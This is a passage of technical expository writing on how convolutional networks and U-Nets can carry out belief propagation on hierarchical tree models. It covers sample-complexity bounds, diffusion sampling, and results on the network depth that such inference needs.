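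Mei's Theorem 1 concerns a network fitted to data. It takes $n$ independent examples, each a string of leaves with its label, and considers all networks of width $D$ whose weights respect a polynomial bound. Among these it picks the one with the smallest squared error on the examples. (Practitioners normally use cross-entropy instead, and Mei chose squared error to simplify the analysis.) With high probability, the mean squared distance between this network's label probabilities and the true ones is at most a constant times

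$$\frac{v^4K^4d^2\,3^{2L}}{D^2} \;+\; \sqrt{\frac{L\,N}{n}},$$

where $N$ is the number of weights, roughly $D^2(s_1 + \dots + s_L)$, and logarithmic factors are left out. This holds for any $D$ of at least $v^2K^2d\,3^L$.

The first term is the approximation error from the previous theorem, squared, and shrinks as the network gets wider. The second is the generalisation error, the price of judging networks by a finite sample, and it grows with the width because a wider network has more weights to pin down. To bring the total below $\epsilon^2$, the width must be of order $v^2K^2d\,3^L/\epsilon$. The second term then requires

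$$n \;\sim\; \frac{L\,v^4K^4d^2\,3^{2L}\,(s_1+\dots+s_L)}{\epsilon^6}$$

examples, again up to logarithms. Four of the six powers of $1/\epsilon$ come from undoing the square root and two from the width.

If $v = 2$, $K$ is fixed and every node has the same number $s \ge 3$ of children, this is at most about $L^2 s\,d^4/\epsilon^6$. The exponent of $d$ is exactly 4 with three children per node and falls to 3 with nine. This simplified bound doesn't cover binary trees, for which the exponent is about 5.2. Without the avoidable factor $3^L$, the exponent would be 2 in every case. Mei leaves better rates as an open question and suggests that further assumptions about the rules could help.

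As with the width, the formula is far too pessimistic for small trees. For the nine-leaf tree with $\epsilon = 0.1$, it gives about $8 \times 10^{14}$ examples, before the unstated constant and the logarithm. Counting how often each label occurs with each of the 512 strings would reach the same accuracy with about 30,000 examples. But the number of examples needed for counting grows like $2^d$, so for large enough trees it exceeds the formula's polynomial bound.

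The guarantee is also weaker than the approximation theorem because it bounds an average over inputs, so the fitted network may be badly wrong on rare strings. It also assumes that the best-fitting network has been found. Mei acknowledges that this matters, because earlier work on tree models found that when the data lack certain correlations, learning takes exponentially many examples even though the data are hierarchical. His bound does not capture this failure, because it leaves out optimisation.

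### How far the network is from a practical one

Mei's network has the tree built into its layout, with patches that do not overlap. Overlap alone would not invalidate the approximation result. In the nine-leaf tree, a first layer with filters at every position produces seven outputs, of which the first, fourth and seventh belong to true groups of siblings. A second-layer filter that spans all seven can put zero weight on the other four. Suitable weights therefore still exist, but the layout would no longer show the tree, and training would have to find the boundaries between sibling groups.

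The layers are also unusual, because each one counted in the comparison with the tree contains three weight matrices and two rounds of ReLU. Standard filters can imitate the separate small networks for each child, but this takes $s$ times as many filters in the first round. This increases the network's size by a modest factor, and the growth remains polynomial.

This network normalises by subtracting the largest entry, whereas batch and layer normalisation, the usual choices, subtract a mean and divide by a standard deviation. A network without such a step could compute the maximum with ordinary units, since $\max(a,b) = a + \mathrm{ReLU}(b-a)$, but it would need some extra layers.

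The restriction to discrete leaves is harder to remove. The bottom layer needs a separate bump for each symbol. An ordinary grey-scale pixel has 256 possible values, and a colour pixel has about 16.8 million. If every level had 256 symbols, the factor $v^4$ in the sample complexity would be over four billion. Treating these values as unrelated symbols also ignores the similarity between neighbouring shades. Mei lists continuous data as a direction for future research, along with tree models whose belief propagation would match standard convolutions more directly.

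### The Random Hierarchy Model

The Random Hierarchy Model violates both of Mei's assumptions, although Ren and colleagues describe his tree model as similar to it. For the Random Hierarchy Model's rules to be factorised, each symbol's children would have to be independent, so the groups it can generate would have to form a complete grid. A symbol that can generate (1,5) and (2,7), for example, would also have to generate (1,7) and (2,5). Random rules almost never meet this condition. With 32 symbols and eight random pairs per symbol, the chance that a given symbol's pairs form a grid is about one in 40 billion.

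The groups that never occur violate the other assumption. Their probability is zero, and no finite $K$ satisfies $1/K \le 0$, so the formula gives no finite width. The theorem's conclusion would also fail when the leaves are clean, because every wrong label then has a true probability of exactly zero, while a softmax always returns a positive probability. The difference of logarithms is therefore infinite for every network that ends in a softmax, however accurate it is.

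Ren and colleagues therefore use a different measure of success, the Euclidean distance between the network's output and the vector with a one in the position of the correct label and zeros elsewhere. They also use a different layer, which joins the vectors of the $s$ children into one long vector, applies a fixed nonlinear map, multiplies the result by a trainable matrix and rescales the output to sum to one. Because the nonlinear map acts on all the children together, the layer can handle joint rules. The patches again match the tree, and Ren and colleagues list the case of an unknown tree as an open question.

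Their simplest construction assumes that the designer also knows the production rules. The nonlinear map multiplies the entries of the children's vectors in every combination, giving one product for each conceivable group of children. With clean leaves, one product is 1 and the rest are 0. The matrix then works as a lookup table that returns the group's only possible parent, and the next layer does the same with the parents. With 32 symbols and two children per parent, each patch has 1,024 products and each matrix has 32,768 entries. If each symbol can produce eight pairs, only 256 of those entries are nonzero. Ren and colleagues call the construction robust but slightly wasteful.

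They present the layer for symbols known with certainty, but it can also process uncertain ones. If each child's vector contains beliefs instead of a single 1, the map multiplies the beliefs for every group, the matrix adds up the products over the groups that each parent can generate, and the rescaling makes the results sum to 1. This is exactly the joint update of belief propagation. In the earlier example with the parents X and Y, the layer returns the same 0.82 and 0.18.

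A convolutional network with multiplying units can therefore carry out the upward pass for the Random Hierarchy Model exactly, even when the leaves are noisy or masked. The zeros are not a problem because the network never takes a logarithm. ReLU units would still need a proven error bound, because the rescaling divides by the total belief in legal groups. That total can be tiny when the evidence from different children conflicts, so a small error in the products could become a large error in the output.

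This construction gives each parent its own label, which a network trained only on leaves and root labels could not be expected to reproduce. Ren and colleagues show that a layer can instead represent a group of children by the probability of each root label given that group. Groups with the same parent (synonyms) get identical probabilities, because once the parent is known, the root doesn't depend on which group appeared. Groups with different parents usually get different probabilities, but the difference shrinks with distance from the root. For random rules, it is roughly proportional to $m^{-\ell/2}$ at level $\ell$. With $m = 8$ synonyms per symbol, this factor is about 0.35 one level below the root and 0.0007 seven levels below it. Cagnetta and colleagues had argued for this rate heuristically, and Ren and colleagues prove a version of it for random rules that keep the first symbol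 of each group uniformly distributed.

The next layer then only has to recognise which lists belong together. In one construction, its nonlinear map is a clustering algorithm that gives each cluster its own symbol, after which the lookup works as before. Another version replaces the clustering with a more common component, random Fourier features. These are sines and cosines of random weighted sums of the input $h$, and the inner product of the features of two inputs is approximately

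$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\|h-h'\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma$ sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. If $\sigma$ is small compared with the distance between clusters and large compared with the spread within them, two versions of the same group get an inner product near one and two different groups get one near zero. For clean leaves and $\sigma = 0.4$, two groups that differ in a single leaf have an inner product of about 0.002. The features thus do nearly the same job as the clustering, and this is the version for which Ren and colleagues prove that layer-by-layer training works.

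Both versions find the label when the leaves are clean, but neither performs belief propagation when the leaves are uncertain. Clustering assigns each group to a single parent and discards the alternatives, while random features weight the alternatives by distance instead of probability. With two symbols and $\sigma = 0.4$, a matrix fitted to clean leaves would treat a leaf with beliefs (0.9, 0.1) roughly as if they were (0.993, 0.007). The intermediate vectors also contain probabilities of root labels, whereas belief propagation's messages contain probabilities of latent symbols. A researcher looking for beliefs about latent symbols inside such a network would first have to translate between the two, which is possible on clean leaves whenever different parents have different lists.

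## U-Nets and the two-pass algorithm for removing noise

A classifier needs only the root's marginal, but a denoiser has to estimate every leaf, and most of the evidence about a leaf usually lies outside its own branch. After the upward pass, a single downward pass from the root carries that evidence to all the leaves. Redrawing the tree with each leaf in turn at the top and rerunning the upward pass would give the same answers, but 1,024 leaves would take 1,024 passes that repeat nearly the same work.

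### The downward pass

In Mei's denoising task, the symbols are the numbers from 1 to $v$, and each reading $z$ is a leaf's clean number plus Gaussian noise of variance one. The upward pass therefore starts from the log-beliefs $h(a) = -(a-z)^2/2$ at each leaf instead of from a known symbol. Otherwise it runs as in classification, where each parent $u$ adds the messages $q_c$ from its children $c$ to get $h_u$. The algorithm stores every $h$ and $q$.

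Let $b_u$ be the logarithm of the full marginal at node $u$, up to an added constant. At the root, $b$ equals $h$, because every leaf lies below it. For the $i$-th child $c$ of node $u$,

$$b_c(a) = h_c(a) + \log \sum_x \psi_i(x,a)\, e^{\,b_u(x) - q_c(x)}.$$

The first term is the evidence from below the child, and the second is the evidence from the rest of the tree. The rule table is the same as in the upward pass, but the sum now runs over the parent's symbols instead of the child's. At a leaf, a softmax turns $b$ into probabilities, and the average of the numbers 1 to $v$ under these probabilities is the Bayes denoiser's output. (Mei's arrows point the other way: his "downward" process runs from the leaves to the root.)

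Subtracting $q_c$ is the logarithmic form of the division that Pearl's algorithm uses to prevent feedback. The parent's total $b_u$ already contains the child's own message, and without the subtraction the downward pass would return that message to the child as if it were new evidence.

Joint rules need a different step, because the parent's log-belief is then no longer a sum with one term per child, so there is nothing to subtract. The message to child $i$ is instead proportional to

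$$\sum_x \pi_u(x) \sum_{a_j,\; j \ne i} \psi(x; a_1,\dots,a_s) \prod_{j\ne i} \nu_{c_j}(a_j), \qquad a_i = a,$$

where $\pi_u$ is the evidence that reaches the parent from outside its subtree and $\nu_{c_j}$ is the upward belief of child $j$. The child's own belief never enters the formula. A network for the Random Hierarchy Model would therefore need decoder filters that read the siblings' stored beliefs across the whole patch.

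### One leaf, followed up and down

Consider a tree with two symbols, two levels and two children per node, which gives it four leaves. As in the nine-leaf example, each child copies its parent with probability 0.8 and the root is equally likely to be 1 or 2. The readings at the leaves are 1.8, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5. A reading of $z$ gives symbol 1 log-odds of $1.5 - z$, so the first reading slightly favors symbol 2 and the others favor symbol 1. Because the rule table is symmetric, messages in both directions pass through the function $g$ from the earlier example.

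| Step | Log-odds of symbol 1 (rounded) |
|---|---|
| Four leaves, own readings | −0.300, 1, 1, 1 |
| Messages from the leaves | −0.179, 0.569, 0.569, 0.569 |
| Left parent and right parent | 0.390 and 1.139 |
| Their messages to the root | 0.232 and 0.639 |
| Root | 0.871 |
| Root minus the left parent's message | 0.639 |
| Message down to the left parent | 0.375 |
| Left parent, all evidence | 0.765 |
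| Left parent minus the first leaf's message | 0.945 |
| Message down to the first leaf | 0.541 |
| First leaf, all evidence | 0.241 |

The first leaf is a 1 with probability 0.56, and its denoised value is 1.44. The estimate would be 1.57 using only the leaf's own reading, and 1.49 using its sibling's reading as well. The rest of the change comes from the two leaves on the other side of the tree, through the root.

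Suppose instead that the first leaf reads 2.5 and the other three read 1.5, a value that carries no information. The correct probability of symbol 2 at the first leaf is then 0.73, based on its own reading alone. Without the subtraction, the algorithm would return 0.81, because the leaf's evidence would come back to it from both the parent and the root.

### The parts of the U-Net

Researchers first developed the U-Net to outline structures in biomedical images, a task in which the output has to be as large as the input. The first half, the encoder, is a convolutional network that shrinks the image step by step. The second half, the decoder, enlarges the result. Long skip connections pass each encoder layer's output directly to the decoder layer of the same resolution. Mei matches these parts to the two-pass algorithm.

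| Two-pass belief propagation | U-Net |
|---|---|
| upward pass | encoder |
| sum of the children's messages | average pooling |
| belief at the root | narrowest layer |
| copy of the parent's $b_u$ to every child | up-sampling |
| stored lists $h_c$ and $q_c$ | long skip connections |
| subtraction, rule table, addition of $h_c$ | decoder layer |
| average over the leaf's symbols | output at one pixel |

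In the upward pass, each parent merges $s$ lists into one. The downward pass restores the original size by giving all $s$ children the same list. The children's lists differ only after the decoder subtracts each child's own message and adds that child's evidence, both of which it can get only from the encoder. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) describes the downward process as mixing upward and downward messages.

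Without skip connections, all information about the input would have to pass through the narrowest layer. In Mei's network that layer holds $v$ numbers, however many leaves there are. In the four-leaf example it holds only the log-odds of the root, 0.871, and no decoder could recover four separate readings from that. Mei notes that the usual explanations of skip connections, such as better information flow and stronger gradients in training, are often anecdotal. In the two-pass algorithm, skip connections have a specific function, which is to give the decoder the information that the narrowest layer leaves out.

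This network differs from practical ones in mostly the same ways as the classifier does. In addition, a practical decoder usually places the skipped vectors beside the up-sampled ones and applies a filter to both, but that filter can still subtract one from the other by using weights of 1 and −1. Pooling by averages instead of sums only rescales the numbers, and later weights can undo that.

The match also lets us predict something about the weights that we could not predict from the classifier. Encoder and decoder layers at the same level should use the same rule table, with one summing over the table's columns and the other over its rows. Mei's U-Net does not enforce this, because its two halves have separate weights. The relation might be hard to see in a trained network, as the two halves could represent the symbols differently.

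### What the theorems guarantee

Theorem 6 of Mei's preprint keeps the assumptions of the classification theorem: factorised rules, with every table entry between $1/K$ and $K$. For any $\delta > 0$, give each small network a width of

$$D = 4\left\lceil \frac{v^3K^2d\,18^L}{\delta}\right\rceil.$$

Then there are weights for which the U-Net's estimate of every leaf is within $\delta$ of the Bayes denoiser's for every noisy input, including readings far outside the range of the symbols. The normalisation makes this possible by keeping the largest log-belief at zero, however extreme the reading. With $\delta = 0.1$, if the Bayes denoiser's estimate of the first leaf is 1.44, the U-Net's could be anywhere from 1.34 to 1.54.

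The proof reuses the ReLU approximations from the classification theorem, so the new factors come from the second pass and the output. The extra $v$ is needed because the output step converts log-beliefs into an average of numbers as large as $v$. The upward pass contributes a factor of $3^L d$, as before, and the downward pass contributes a further $6^L$. At each level down, both the parent's total and the subtracted message may be wrong, which doubles the error, and normalisation may double it again. Mei rounds the resulting factor of four up to six to cover the new errors at that level. For the nine-leaf tree with $K = 5$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the width is 23,328,000, which is 72 times the width for classification.

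Most of this growth is avoidable. The error in a child's message enters the parent's total, but the decoder then subtracts the same message, so the error cancels. If errors are measured up to an added constant, as in the earlier improvement of the classification bound, the error at a leaf is then at most the error of one small network times the number of messages that flow towards that leaf, which is one per branch of the tree. The nine-leaf tree has 12 such messages, compared with the factor of 2,916 in Mei's bound. When each parent has at least two children, the number of messages is always below $2d$, so the bound does not need the factor $18^L$.

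Theorem 4 concerns learning from examples. (It is Theorem 2 in Mei's published version.) Each example pairs a clean string with a noisy copy, and the theorem considers the U-Net with the smallest squared error on $n$ of them. To bring its mean squared distance from the Bayes denoiser below $\epsilon^2$ per leaf, it is enough to have

$$n \;\sim\; \frac{L\,v^{10}K^4d^2\,18^{2L}(s_1+\dots+s_L)}{\epsilon^6}$$

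examples, up to logarithms. With two symbols, a fixed $K$ and the same number $s \ge 3$ of children at every node, this is at most about $L^2 s\,d^8/\epsilon^6$. The exponent of $d$ is about 7.3 for three children per node and would be about 10.3 for binary trees, which the simplified bound leaves out.

In a tree with three children per node, each additional level multiplies the required number of examples by 2,916, ignoring the slower-growing factor $L^2$. Without the factor $18^L$, each level would multiply the number by nine. Mei calls the degree of the polynomial substantial and potentially improvable. He describes the result as the first polynomial bound for using U-Nets to learn the Bayes denoiser of a hierarchical model. Like his bound for classification, it assumes that training finds the best-fitting network.

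### From denoising to generating data

A denoiser alone does not generate data. If the readings in the four-leaf tree carry no information, the best estimate of every leaf is 1.5, which is not a symbol. Drawing each leaf separately from its marginal would also fail, because it would ignore the links between leaves.

Diffusion models get around this by denoising many times. Mei describes a version called stochastic localisation, which is equivalent to the standard method up to a change of variables. One first trains a denoiser $\hat m_t$ for each time $t$, on inputs of the form $t x + \sqrt{t}\,g$, where $x$ is a clean string and $g$ is Gaussian noise. The signal grows faster than the noise, so the inputs become clearer with time. To generate a string, one starts at $z_0 = 0$ and follows

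$$dz_t = \hat m_t(z_t)\,dt + dB_t,$$

where $dB_t$ is fresh random noise. In practice one does this in small steps up to a final time $T$ and returns $z_T/T$. Early on, the noise tips the estimates slightly towards some strings and away from others. The denoiser then moves all the leaves in a mutually consistent direction, and the next step starts from there. With the true denoisers, infinitely small steps and an unlimited $T$, the output follows the data distribution exactly.

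The two-pass algorithm fits this scheme well because only its starting values depend on $t$. Apart from terms that the normalisation removes, a leaf's log-beliefs at time $t$ are $az - ta^2/2$, so only the term without the reading $z$ changes with $t$. The algorithm uses the same rule tables at every noise level, and a single U-Net that takes $t$ as an input could likewise use the same weights above its input layer.

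Mei says it is straightforward to combine his learning bound with existing bounds on the error from finite steps, but he does not write out the result. The combination would need far more accurate denoisers, and it would need Theorem 4 to hold at every noise level, whereas he states it for one. By Girsanov's theorem, a standard tool for comparing such processes, the divergence between the generated distribution and the ideal one is at most half the squared denoising error, summed over leaves and time. If the error per leaf is $\epsilon^2$, this bound is $dT\epsilon^2/2$. To keep it constant as the tree grows, $\epsilon^2$ must shrink like $1/(dT)$, which multiplies the number of examples by $(dT)^3$. Since $T$ only has to increase with the logarithm of $d$ for rounding to recover the symbols, the simplified bound then grows roughly like $d^{11}$ instead of $d^8$, which is still polynomial.

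Image generators usually also take a prompt, but Mei leaves such conditional denoisers to future work. In a tree model, one could easily condition on the label by fixing the root's symbol before the downward pass begins.

### A rival explanation: noise drowns fine detail first

*A Unified Framework for U-Net Design and Analysis* (Williams, Falck and colleagues, 2023) explains the same architecture without latent symbols. It describes an image in Haar wavelets, as its overall average, the difference between its halves, the differences within each half, and so on down to neighbouring pixels. The coarse components correspond to low frequencies and the fine ones to high. The earlier *A Multi-Resolution Framework for U-Nets with Applications to Hierarchical VAEs* (Falck, Williams and colleagues, 2022) proved that average pooling keeps the coarse components and drops the finest differences.

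Averaging 16 pixels that share the same brightness leaves the brightness unchanged and cuts the variance of independent noise to one sixteenth, so coarse components survive noise that hides fine ones. Williams and colleagues prove that the variance of the noise in a diffusion model, measured relative to the coarsest component, doubles with each finer level. Pooling would then discard the components that noise has already hidden, and the network could mainly process what remains. They prove the result about noise only for one channel and one spatial dimension, and they "postulate" that U-Nets exploit the effect.

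The two accounts agree on some data. For the four-leaf tree, one can compute the variance of the clean leaves along each pattern, in units of a single leaf's variance. The last column of the table is for a tree with one rule changed, so that every second leaf takes the opposite of its parent's symbol with probability 0.8.

| Pattern across the four leaves | All leaves copy | Second leaves reverse |
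|---|---|---|
| (+, +, +, +) | 1.62 | 0.64 |
| (+, +, −, −) | 1.10 | 0.64 |
| (+, −, +, −) | 0.64 | 1.62 |
| (+, −, −, +) | 0.64 | 1.10 |

Noise adds the same variance to every pattern. When all leaves copy their parents, the tree structure causes noise to obscure the differences between siblings first, as Williams and colleagues would expect. Under strong noise, the function $g$ is also nearly linear, so the upward pass does little more than average the readings.

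When the second leaves are reversed, most of the signal is in the fine detail, and averaging the raw readings discards it. Belief propagation is no harder than before, and Mei's bounds don't change, because $v$, $K$, $d$ and $L$ are the same. His network transforms each leaf before pooling, so it can undo the reversal before averaging.

This conflicts with the frequency account if the encoder's only job is to remove detail that noise has swamped. But Williams and colleagues also allow an encoder to learn a better description of the data before pooling. If that description can be a list of log-beliefs about latent symbols, the two accounts are compatible.

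Williams and colleagues tested a U-Net whose encoder only averages and has no weights to learn, and used the parameters this freed to enlarge the decoder. It beat an ordinary U-Net of equal size at predicting fluid flow, with an error of 0.0040 against 0.0057 on the Navier–Stokes equations. In diffusion models for images it was competitive but worse, which they attribute to a poor choice of wavelets. The gap would also appear if a learned encoder computes evidence about hidden parts, so this experiment does not show which explanation is right.

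The different roles of a U-Net's layers don't help distinguish the two accounts either. *Revisiting Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that deep decoder layers contribute mostly low frequencies and shallow ones mostly high frequencies. Both accounts predict this, and the low resolution of the deep layers makes it almost unavoidable.

Changing the noise is more informative. In *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025) added noise so that all frequencies lost their signal at the same rate. The resulting models performed about as well as ordinary diffusion models on standard image benchmarks. Good image generation therefore doesn't depend on fine detail disappearing first, which weakens the frequency account as an explanation of why diffusion works. The result doesn't show why pooling helps. To test that, one could train networks with and without pooling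 under both kinds of noise. If pooling helps because frequencies lose their signal in a particular order, its advantage should shrink when they all lose it at the same rate.

Data from the two four-leaf trees, or larger versions of them, would allow a cleaner comparison. A U-Net with a fixed averaging encoder should lose much of the evidence from distant leaves on the tree whose second leaves reverse, while one with a learned encoder should do equally well on both trees.

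One could also examine how a trained denoiser's output responds to small changes in its input. *On Inductive Biases That Enable Generalization of Diffusion Transformers* (An, Wang et al., 2024) finds that U-Nets respond along oscillating patterns, which it does not find in a diffusion transformer. For the exact denoiser with noise of variance one, these responses equal the covariances between the clean leaves given the readings, and belief propagation can compute those covariances on a tree. If a U-Net's responses matched them, that would show that the U-Net has learned the right function, but not how it computes it. To test Mei's account of the mechanism, one would check whether the encoder's vectors predict the log-beliefs about latent symbols better than local averages of the readings do.

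## How much depth the inference needs

Mei's convolutional classifier has one layer for every level of the tree. His theorem shows that this depth is enough, but a shallower network might also be enough. Researchers have studied this question mainly on a simple tree model called the broadcast process.

### The broadcast process and its threshold

The root takes a random symbol. Each child copies its parent's symbol with probability $\theta$ and otherwise draws one uniformly from all $v$ symbols. The nine-leaf tree is an example with two symbols and $\theta = 0.6$, where a child matches its parent with probability $0.6 + 0.4/2 = 0.8$. The rules are factorised and, for $\theta < 1$, have no zero probabilities, so Mei's theorems apply. The question is whether the leaves still allow a better-than-random guess about the root as the number of levels $L$ grows without limit.

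The simplest method is to count. With the two symbols written as $+1$ and $-1$ and $s$ children per node, the sum of the leaves has an expected value of $\pm(s\theta)^L$, depending on the root. If the $s^L$ leaves varied independently, the standard deviation would be about $s^{L/2}$. The signal would then outgrow the noise if $s\theta^2 > 1$ and disappear in it if $s\theta^2 < 1$. The leaves are not independent, because a copying error near the root affects a whole branch, but the threshold stays where it is. Given the root, the variance of the sum divided by its squared mean is

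$$(1-\theta^2)\sum_{j=1}^{L} (s\theta^2)^{-j}.$$

In the nine-leaf tree, $s\theta^2$ is 1.08, and this ratio levels off at 8 as one adds levels. With two children per node instead of three, $s\theta^2$ is 0.72. The ratio then reaches about 59 after ten levels and keeps growing. The value $s\theta^2 = 1$ is called the Kesten–Stigum threshold, after the two probabilists who identified it in 1966. (Papers on the subject usually write $d$ for the number of children.)

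For two symbols, belief propagation fails at the same point. Mossel (2020), in *Simplicity and Complexity of Belief-Propagation*, sketches a proof for binary trees. Let $M$ be the probability that belief propagation gives to $+1$ at a node, minus the probability it gives to $-1$, using only the leaves below. If the two children have differences $M_1$ and $M_2$, then

$$M = \frac{\theta(M_1+M_2)}{1+\theta^2M_1M_2}.$$

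Each level therefore multiplies the average of $M^2$ by at most $2\theta^2$. For $\theta = 0.6$, the average is below 0.04 after ten levels, so the root's probabilities are usually close to one half.

Depth may add little accuracy even above the threshold. Over all strings that the nine-leaf tree can generate, counting gives the right root 82.4 per cent of the time and belief propagation 83.0 per cent. *Statistical mechanics of linear classification on hierarchical tree data* (Garnier-Brun, Kulka and Lucibello, 2026) likewise finds that counting is nearly as accurate as belief propagation on binary trees with two symbols. It also shows that a linear classifier trained on unlimited data would learn to count, because swapping two branches below any node leaves the distribution unchanged, so the best weights are equal.

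Less depth may also be enough when every node, not only each leaf, has some noisy evidence. *The Value of Depth in Message Passing on Sparse Graphs* (Baranwal, 2026) analyses a simplified form of belief propagation in this setting. Below the threshold, stopping after $\ell$ layers changes the error rate by at most a constant times $\kappa^{(\ell+1)/3}$, where $\kappa$ is the counterpart of $s\theta^2$. The useful number of layers therefore depends on the desired accuracy, not on the size of the graph. However, Baranwal does not prove that any layer after the first is necessary.

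### Where counting fails and recursion works

With many symbols, one can recover the root even below the threshold. Suppose each node has 20 children, $\theta$ is 0.2 and there are 10,000 symbols, so that $s\theta^2 = 0.8$. On average, four children copy their parent, and the others rarely agree with one another. One can therefore work up the tree, giving each node a symbol that at least two of its children share, or leaving it undecided if there is none.

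If this rule infers a child correctly with probability $p$, then the probability that the child copied its parent and was also inferred correctly is $0.2p$. The rule needs at least two such children out of 20 to infer the parent. Starting from $p = 1$ at the leaves, the success rate falls to 0.93 one level up, then to 0.91, and settles near 0.90 however deep the tree is. Chance agreements between children reduce it by at most about three percentage points.

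Counting fails in the limit of infinite depth, but slowly. In this example, the count of the root's symbol stays more than one standard deviation above its expected value until the tree has about 34 levels and more than $10^{44}$ leaves. Results about what happens below the threshold therefore describe very deep trees, and a shallow method can still work on a tree of realistic size.

Mossel proved in *Deep Learning and Hierarchical Generative Models* that there is a gap between belief propagation and one-layer networks below the threshold, for large $v$ and $1/s < \theta < 1/\sqrt{s}$. The expected number of leaves that hold an unbroken copy of the root's symbol is $(s\theta)^L$, which grows with $L$ only if $\theta$ is above the lower limit of this range, $1/s$.

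### Mossel's shallow and deep algorithms

Mossel's main theorems concern a different task. Each leaf of his tree is a complete data point, such as the DNA sequence of a species, and each position in the sequence evolves by its own broadcast process. Labels such as "dog" apply to whole branches. An algorithm receives the labels of some leaves and must find the rest. Two extended versions of the model also re-encode the symbols from parent to child, and one of them includes interactions between neighbouring positions.

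Mossel defines a *shallow* algorithm as one that uses the labelled sequences only through summary counts of how often, for each label, each symbol occurs at each position or each combination of symbols occurs in a small set of positions. It may use all the unlabelled sequences and any amount of computation. A *local* algorithm has access to the full labelled data but must label each new sequence without using the other unlabelled ones. Mossel calls an algorithm *deep* if it is neither shallow nor local.

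His deep algorithm compares sequences to find close relatives, estimates their ancestors' sequences, and repeats this with the ancestors until it has rebuilt the tree. It then gives each label to the whole branch below the last common ancestor of the examples with that label. This works with high probability if $s\theta^2 > 1$, or if $s\theta$ exceeds one by a fixed margin and $v$ is large enough. The sequence length must also be at least a constant times the logarithm of the number of leaves, and the examples of each label must be spread over at least two sub-branches.

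If $s\theta^2 < 1$, Mossel constructs cases in which a shallow algorithm labels a random leaf hardly better than chance. The proof starts with the bottom few levels of the tree. Since counting fails, the symbol counts below a node have almost the same distribution whatever the node's symbol is. One can therefore generate the counts by drawing them, with probability $1-\delta$, from a distribution that does not depend on the node's symbol, and otherwise from one that does. The counts are then no more informative than a smaller tree whose leaves are each observed with probability $\delta$. Janson and Mossel proved in 2004 that, when $s\theta^2 < 1$ and $\delta$ is small enough, the information such sparse observations give about the root decays exponentially with depth. The labelled counts are therefore nearly independent of which branch has which label.

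This separation is proved, but it does not limit the number of layers in a network. A two-layer network trained on complete labelled sequences is not shallow in Mossel's sense. He leaves open whether a shallow network can perform belief propagation, except in the one-layer case. He asks whether, for large $v$ and $\theta$ between $1/s$ and $1/\sqrt{s}$, the output of belief propagation is uncorrelated with that of every polynomial-size network whose depth grows more slowly than $L$.

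### Circuits with a fixed number of layers

Moitra, Mossel and Sandon (2019) study depth directly in *Parallels Between Phase Transitions and Circuit Complexity?*, using three standard circuit classes. Each allows a number of gates polynomial in the number of leaves $n$.

- $\mathrm{AC}^0$ circuits have a fixed number of layers of AND, OR and NOT gates.
- $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits also have a fixed number of layers, but their gates compare a weighted sum with a threshold, as in a simple neural network.
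- $\mathrm{NC}^1$ circuits have AND and OR gates with two inputs each, and their depth may grow in proportion to $\log n$, and so to the number of levels in the tree.

$\mathrm{NC}^1$ circuits can do everything that $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits can. Most complexity theorists expect the reverse to be false, but nobody has proved it.

| Task | Model | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat guessing by a fixed margin | two symbols, any $0<\theta<1$ | $\mathrm{AC}^0$ fails | proved |
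| Match belief propagation's average accuracy | two symbols, $s\theta^2$ above some constant | $\mathrm{TC}^0$ succeeds | proved; conjectured for all $s\theta^2 > 1$ |
| Make a near-optimal guess for every string | two symbols, certain $s$ and $\theta$ | $\mathrm{TC}^0$ fails | proved if $\mathrm{TC}^0 \ne \mathrm{NC}^1$ |
| Beat guessing by a fixed margin | one model with 16 symbols, below the threshold | $\mathrm{TC}^0$ fails | proved if $\mathrm{TC}^0 \ne \mathrm{NC}^1$ |

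The first result implies little about neural networks, because $\mathrm{AC}^0$ circuits cannot take a majority vote. The second is a direct argument against needing one layer per level, because its circuit has the same number of layers however deep the tree is. The circuit takes a majority vote among the leaves below each node near the top of the tree, then uses a table to look up the best guess at the root for that pattern of votes. With ten children per node and six levels, it would take ten votes of 100,000 leaves each and use a table of 1,024 rows. The votes are sometimes wrong, but when $s\theta^2$ is large, these errors do not affect the accuracy at the root in the limit of deep trees.

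The third result is relevant to Mei's error bound, which holds for every string of leaves. Threshold circuits can simulate any ReLU network with a fixed number of layers, polynomial size and weights of polynomially many digits. So if $\mathrm{TC}^0 \ne \mathrm{NC}^1$, no such network can match his guarantee in these cases, although one might still be accurate on typical strings.

The 16-symbol model is harder because $\mathrm{TC}^0$ circuits fail even on typical strings if $\mathrm{TC}^0$ and $\mathrm{NC}^1$ differ, while belief propagation finds the root with a probability of at least 0.999. Moitra and colleagues first build a version with 3,600 symbols, each a pair of permutations of five objects. A child's two permutations are random, except that their product equals the parent's first permutation with probability two thirds and its second with probability one third. Given enough children,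 the two most common products identify the parent. The same tree can also be generated from a long list of permutations, where products over the list determine the root and a single item determines each leaf. Guessing the root from the leaves then amounts to multiplying out the list, a problem known to be as hard as any in $\mathrm{NC}^1$.

Moitra and colleagues conjecture that beating a random guess is equally hard wherever it is possible below the threshold, but they have proved it only for this specially built model.

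### Polynomials of low degree

Another way to restrict a method is to limit how many leaves it can combine at once. A function has degree $D$ if it is a sum of terms that each depend on at most $D$ leaves. Counting has degree one. Koehler and Mossel (2021), in *Reconstruction on Trees and Low-Degree Polynomials*, prove that for some trees even functions of degree $n^c$, for a constant $c > 0$, have no correlation with the root.

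One of their examples has three symbols. A parent with symbol 1 generates a 1 or a 3 with equal probability, and a parent with symbol 3 always generates a 2. A parent with symbol 2 generates a 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. A grandchild has these same probabilities whatever the grandparent's symbol, so a single grandchild on its own carries no information about the grandparent.

Branches of the tree connect any chosen set of leaves to the root. If a node below the root has only one child on these branches, no information passes through it, so we can cut the branch there. Some leaves stay connected to the root only if the branches split at every level below the first, which takes at least $2^{L-1}$ leaves. Any smaller set is independent of the root, so every function of degree below $2^{L-1}$ has exactly zero correlation with the root. With ten children per node and ten levels,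 no set of 511 leaves, out of ten billion, contains any information about the root.

A recursive method succeeds when nodes have enough children. The three parent symbols generate children in different proportions, so the children's frequencies identify the parent, and the same reasoning applies at the next level. The method tolerates a small amount of noise in the leaves.

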